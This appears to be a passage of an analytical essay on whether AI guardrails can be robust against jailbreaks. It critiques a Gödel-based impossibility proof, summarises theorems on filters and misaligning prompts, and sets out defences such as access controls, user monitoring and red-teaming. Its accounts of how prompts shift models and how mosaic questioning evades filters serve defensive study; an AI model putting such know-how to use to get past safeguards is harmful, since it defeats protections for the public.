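In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the broadest claim, a proof by one of its senior scientists that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, contains the proof. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

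Vassilev uses a later version of the theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It resembles the paradox of "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in under fifteen words", a phrase that names the number in twelve. The proof considers statements of the form

"every program that prints the prompt x is longer than *n*"

Only a limited number of programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many prompts, so the statement must be true for most of them. Now suppose a checker could verify a proof of one such statement for a very large *n*. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified proof, and print the corresponding prompt. The program would need only some fixed code and enough space to store *n*, which takes 20 binary digits if *n* is a million. It would therefore be much shorter than *n*, yet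 it would print a prompt that supposedly requires a program longer than *n*. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify any such statement once *n* is large enough, even though many of them are true.

Vassilev's proof doesn't support the conclusion that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. The statement that nobody can prove is about the length of computer programs, not about whether the prompt x is harmful or gets past the guardrails. The proof takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks.

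A simple counterexample is a guardrail that blocks every prompt. It has one rule and blocks infinitely many prompts, so the proof applies to it unchanged, yet no prompt gets through. Such a guardrail is useless, but the theorem doesn't require guardrails to be useful. The bank's chatbot with 500 approved answers is a more practical example, since no prompt can make it write a burglary lesson.

The version for real chatbots, which accept prompts of limited length, has a further problem. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts that case as a success because the checker never accepts the statement. But a checker should reject false statements, and proving the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

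Even where incompleteness applies, it limits what people can prove, not how safe a system can be. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it within a given framework. Similarly, a set of guardrails might stop every harmful prompt without anyone being able to show that it does.

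Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing and applies directly to reframing. Language is ambiguous, so users have endless ways to hide their purpose, and a finite list of rules can't anticipate them all. For example, a question about how people break the encryption that banks use could be for history, academic research or an actual attack. The test results for poems and scholarly tasks support this argument for current chatbots. But unlimited ways to phrase a request don't guarantee that one will work, as the bank's chatbot shows.

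### Do generation-time constraints escape?

Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model itself. This seems to favour generation-time constraints, many of which act inside the model. Whether the theorems also apply to these constraints depends on what they use to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

If its calculations are exact, a decoder that steers by a separate judge is equivalent to a filter that resamples using the same judge. The theorem about output filters therefore also applies to this kind of decoder. If the judge can't distinguish the harmful answers in the theorem from harmless ones, the decoder can't steer away from them.

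The theorems on filters don't cover trained behaviour, because it has no separate judge, but Wolf and colleagues do analyse it. They note that common decoding methods, such as always choosing the most likely token or sampling from a shortlist of likely ones, make no difference, because once the prompt has shifted the whole model towards its bad component, the likely tokens are bad ones.

Choosing the best of several answers doesn't solve this because the system must return one of them and all may be bad, whereas a filter can refuse them all. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a trained model with a filter that can refuse, even if the model alone meets every condition.

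Wolf and colleagues analyze only models with fixed weights that users influence solely through prompts. They recommend methods that control the model while it is writing, such as adjusting its activations, and consider this steering promising but at an early stage. A steered model still assigns a probability to every possible text, so the theorem still applies if the model still has a bad component that meets the conditions. Steering would have to eliminate that component or stop prompts from increasing its weight. A hard mask eliminates exact strings, but not every way of expressing a burglary lesson.

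None of the four results proves that a probe that can stop the answer must fail. Such a probe reads the full model's activations, so it isn't the kind of external filter that Ball and colleagues rule out, and a prompt that shifts the model's behaviour doesn't necessarily escape detection. However, Glukhov and colleagues warn that it could be hard to guarantee that methods based on a model's internals detect harm reliably.

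### Measures beyond the single answer

None of these proofs gives the cost of attacking a commercial chatbot. Wolf and colleagues build their prompts from the bad component, which users of a closed model can't access, though a fine-tuned copy of an open model worked as a substitute in their experiment. Vassilev stresses that his proof doesn't show how to carry out an attack. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differ by a factor of more than 200 between chatbots, which matters to anyone trying to protect one, even if all of them can in principle be broken.

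Glukhov and colleagues therefore want developers to treat harmful answers as a problem of computer security, where people routinely manage risks they can't eliminate. They recommend *access controls*, which give trusted and untrusted users different permissions. A security tester who has proved their identity and shown the network owner's consent could get help that an anonymous user can't. When a model can use tools, similar controls can keep text from an untrusted source away from sensitive data and functions.

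They also recommend monitoring users, which is the most direct response to mosaic prompts but works best against the attacks that require the most questions. Asking 19,200 questions about the digits of a hidden text would leave a very unusual record, but someone who needs only three or four innocent answers is much harder to notice.

Another option is to limit the length of prompts. Wolf and colleagues mention this as a possible protection in theory, since a better-behaved model takes a longer prompt to misalign. But their estimates suggest that a few sentences are enough to misalign a model, and a chatbot that accepted only two or three sentences would be of little use for most work.

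Ball and colleagues argue that developers should spend at least as much on safety as on capability, and that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. Their theorem about fast input filters supports the case against relying on a filter much smaller than the model, but it doesn't show that a larger budget would be enough. Their theorem about output filters holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. Access to the weights helps auditors only if they have methods for finding problems in them.

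The measures NIST presents are continual. Red teams search for new jailbreaks before attackers find them, developers update the guardrails against each one, and operators prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password, told Help Net Security that any change to a model or its prompts should automatically trigger a set of test attacks.

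The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Updating safeguards helps even if it never makes jailbreaks harder to find, because each one works for less time. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find. If it works for 100 days, the attacker pays $100 per day of use. If the developer detects and blocks it after one day, the attacker pays $10,000 for that day.

This calculation favours the defender only when the attacker needs continued access. A criminal who uses a chatbot to run a long campaign against computer networks loses that tool when the jailbreak stops working, and the victims can often repair their systems. Someone who wants a single set of instructions needs the jailbreak to work only once, and a later update can't remove instructions they already have.
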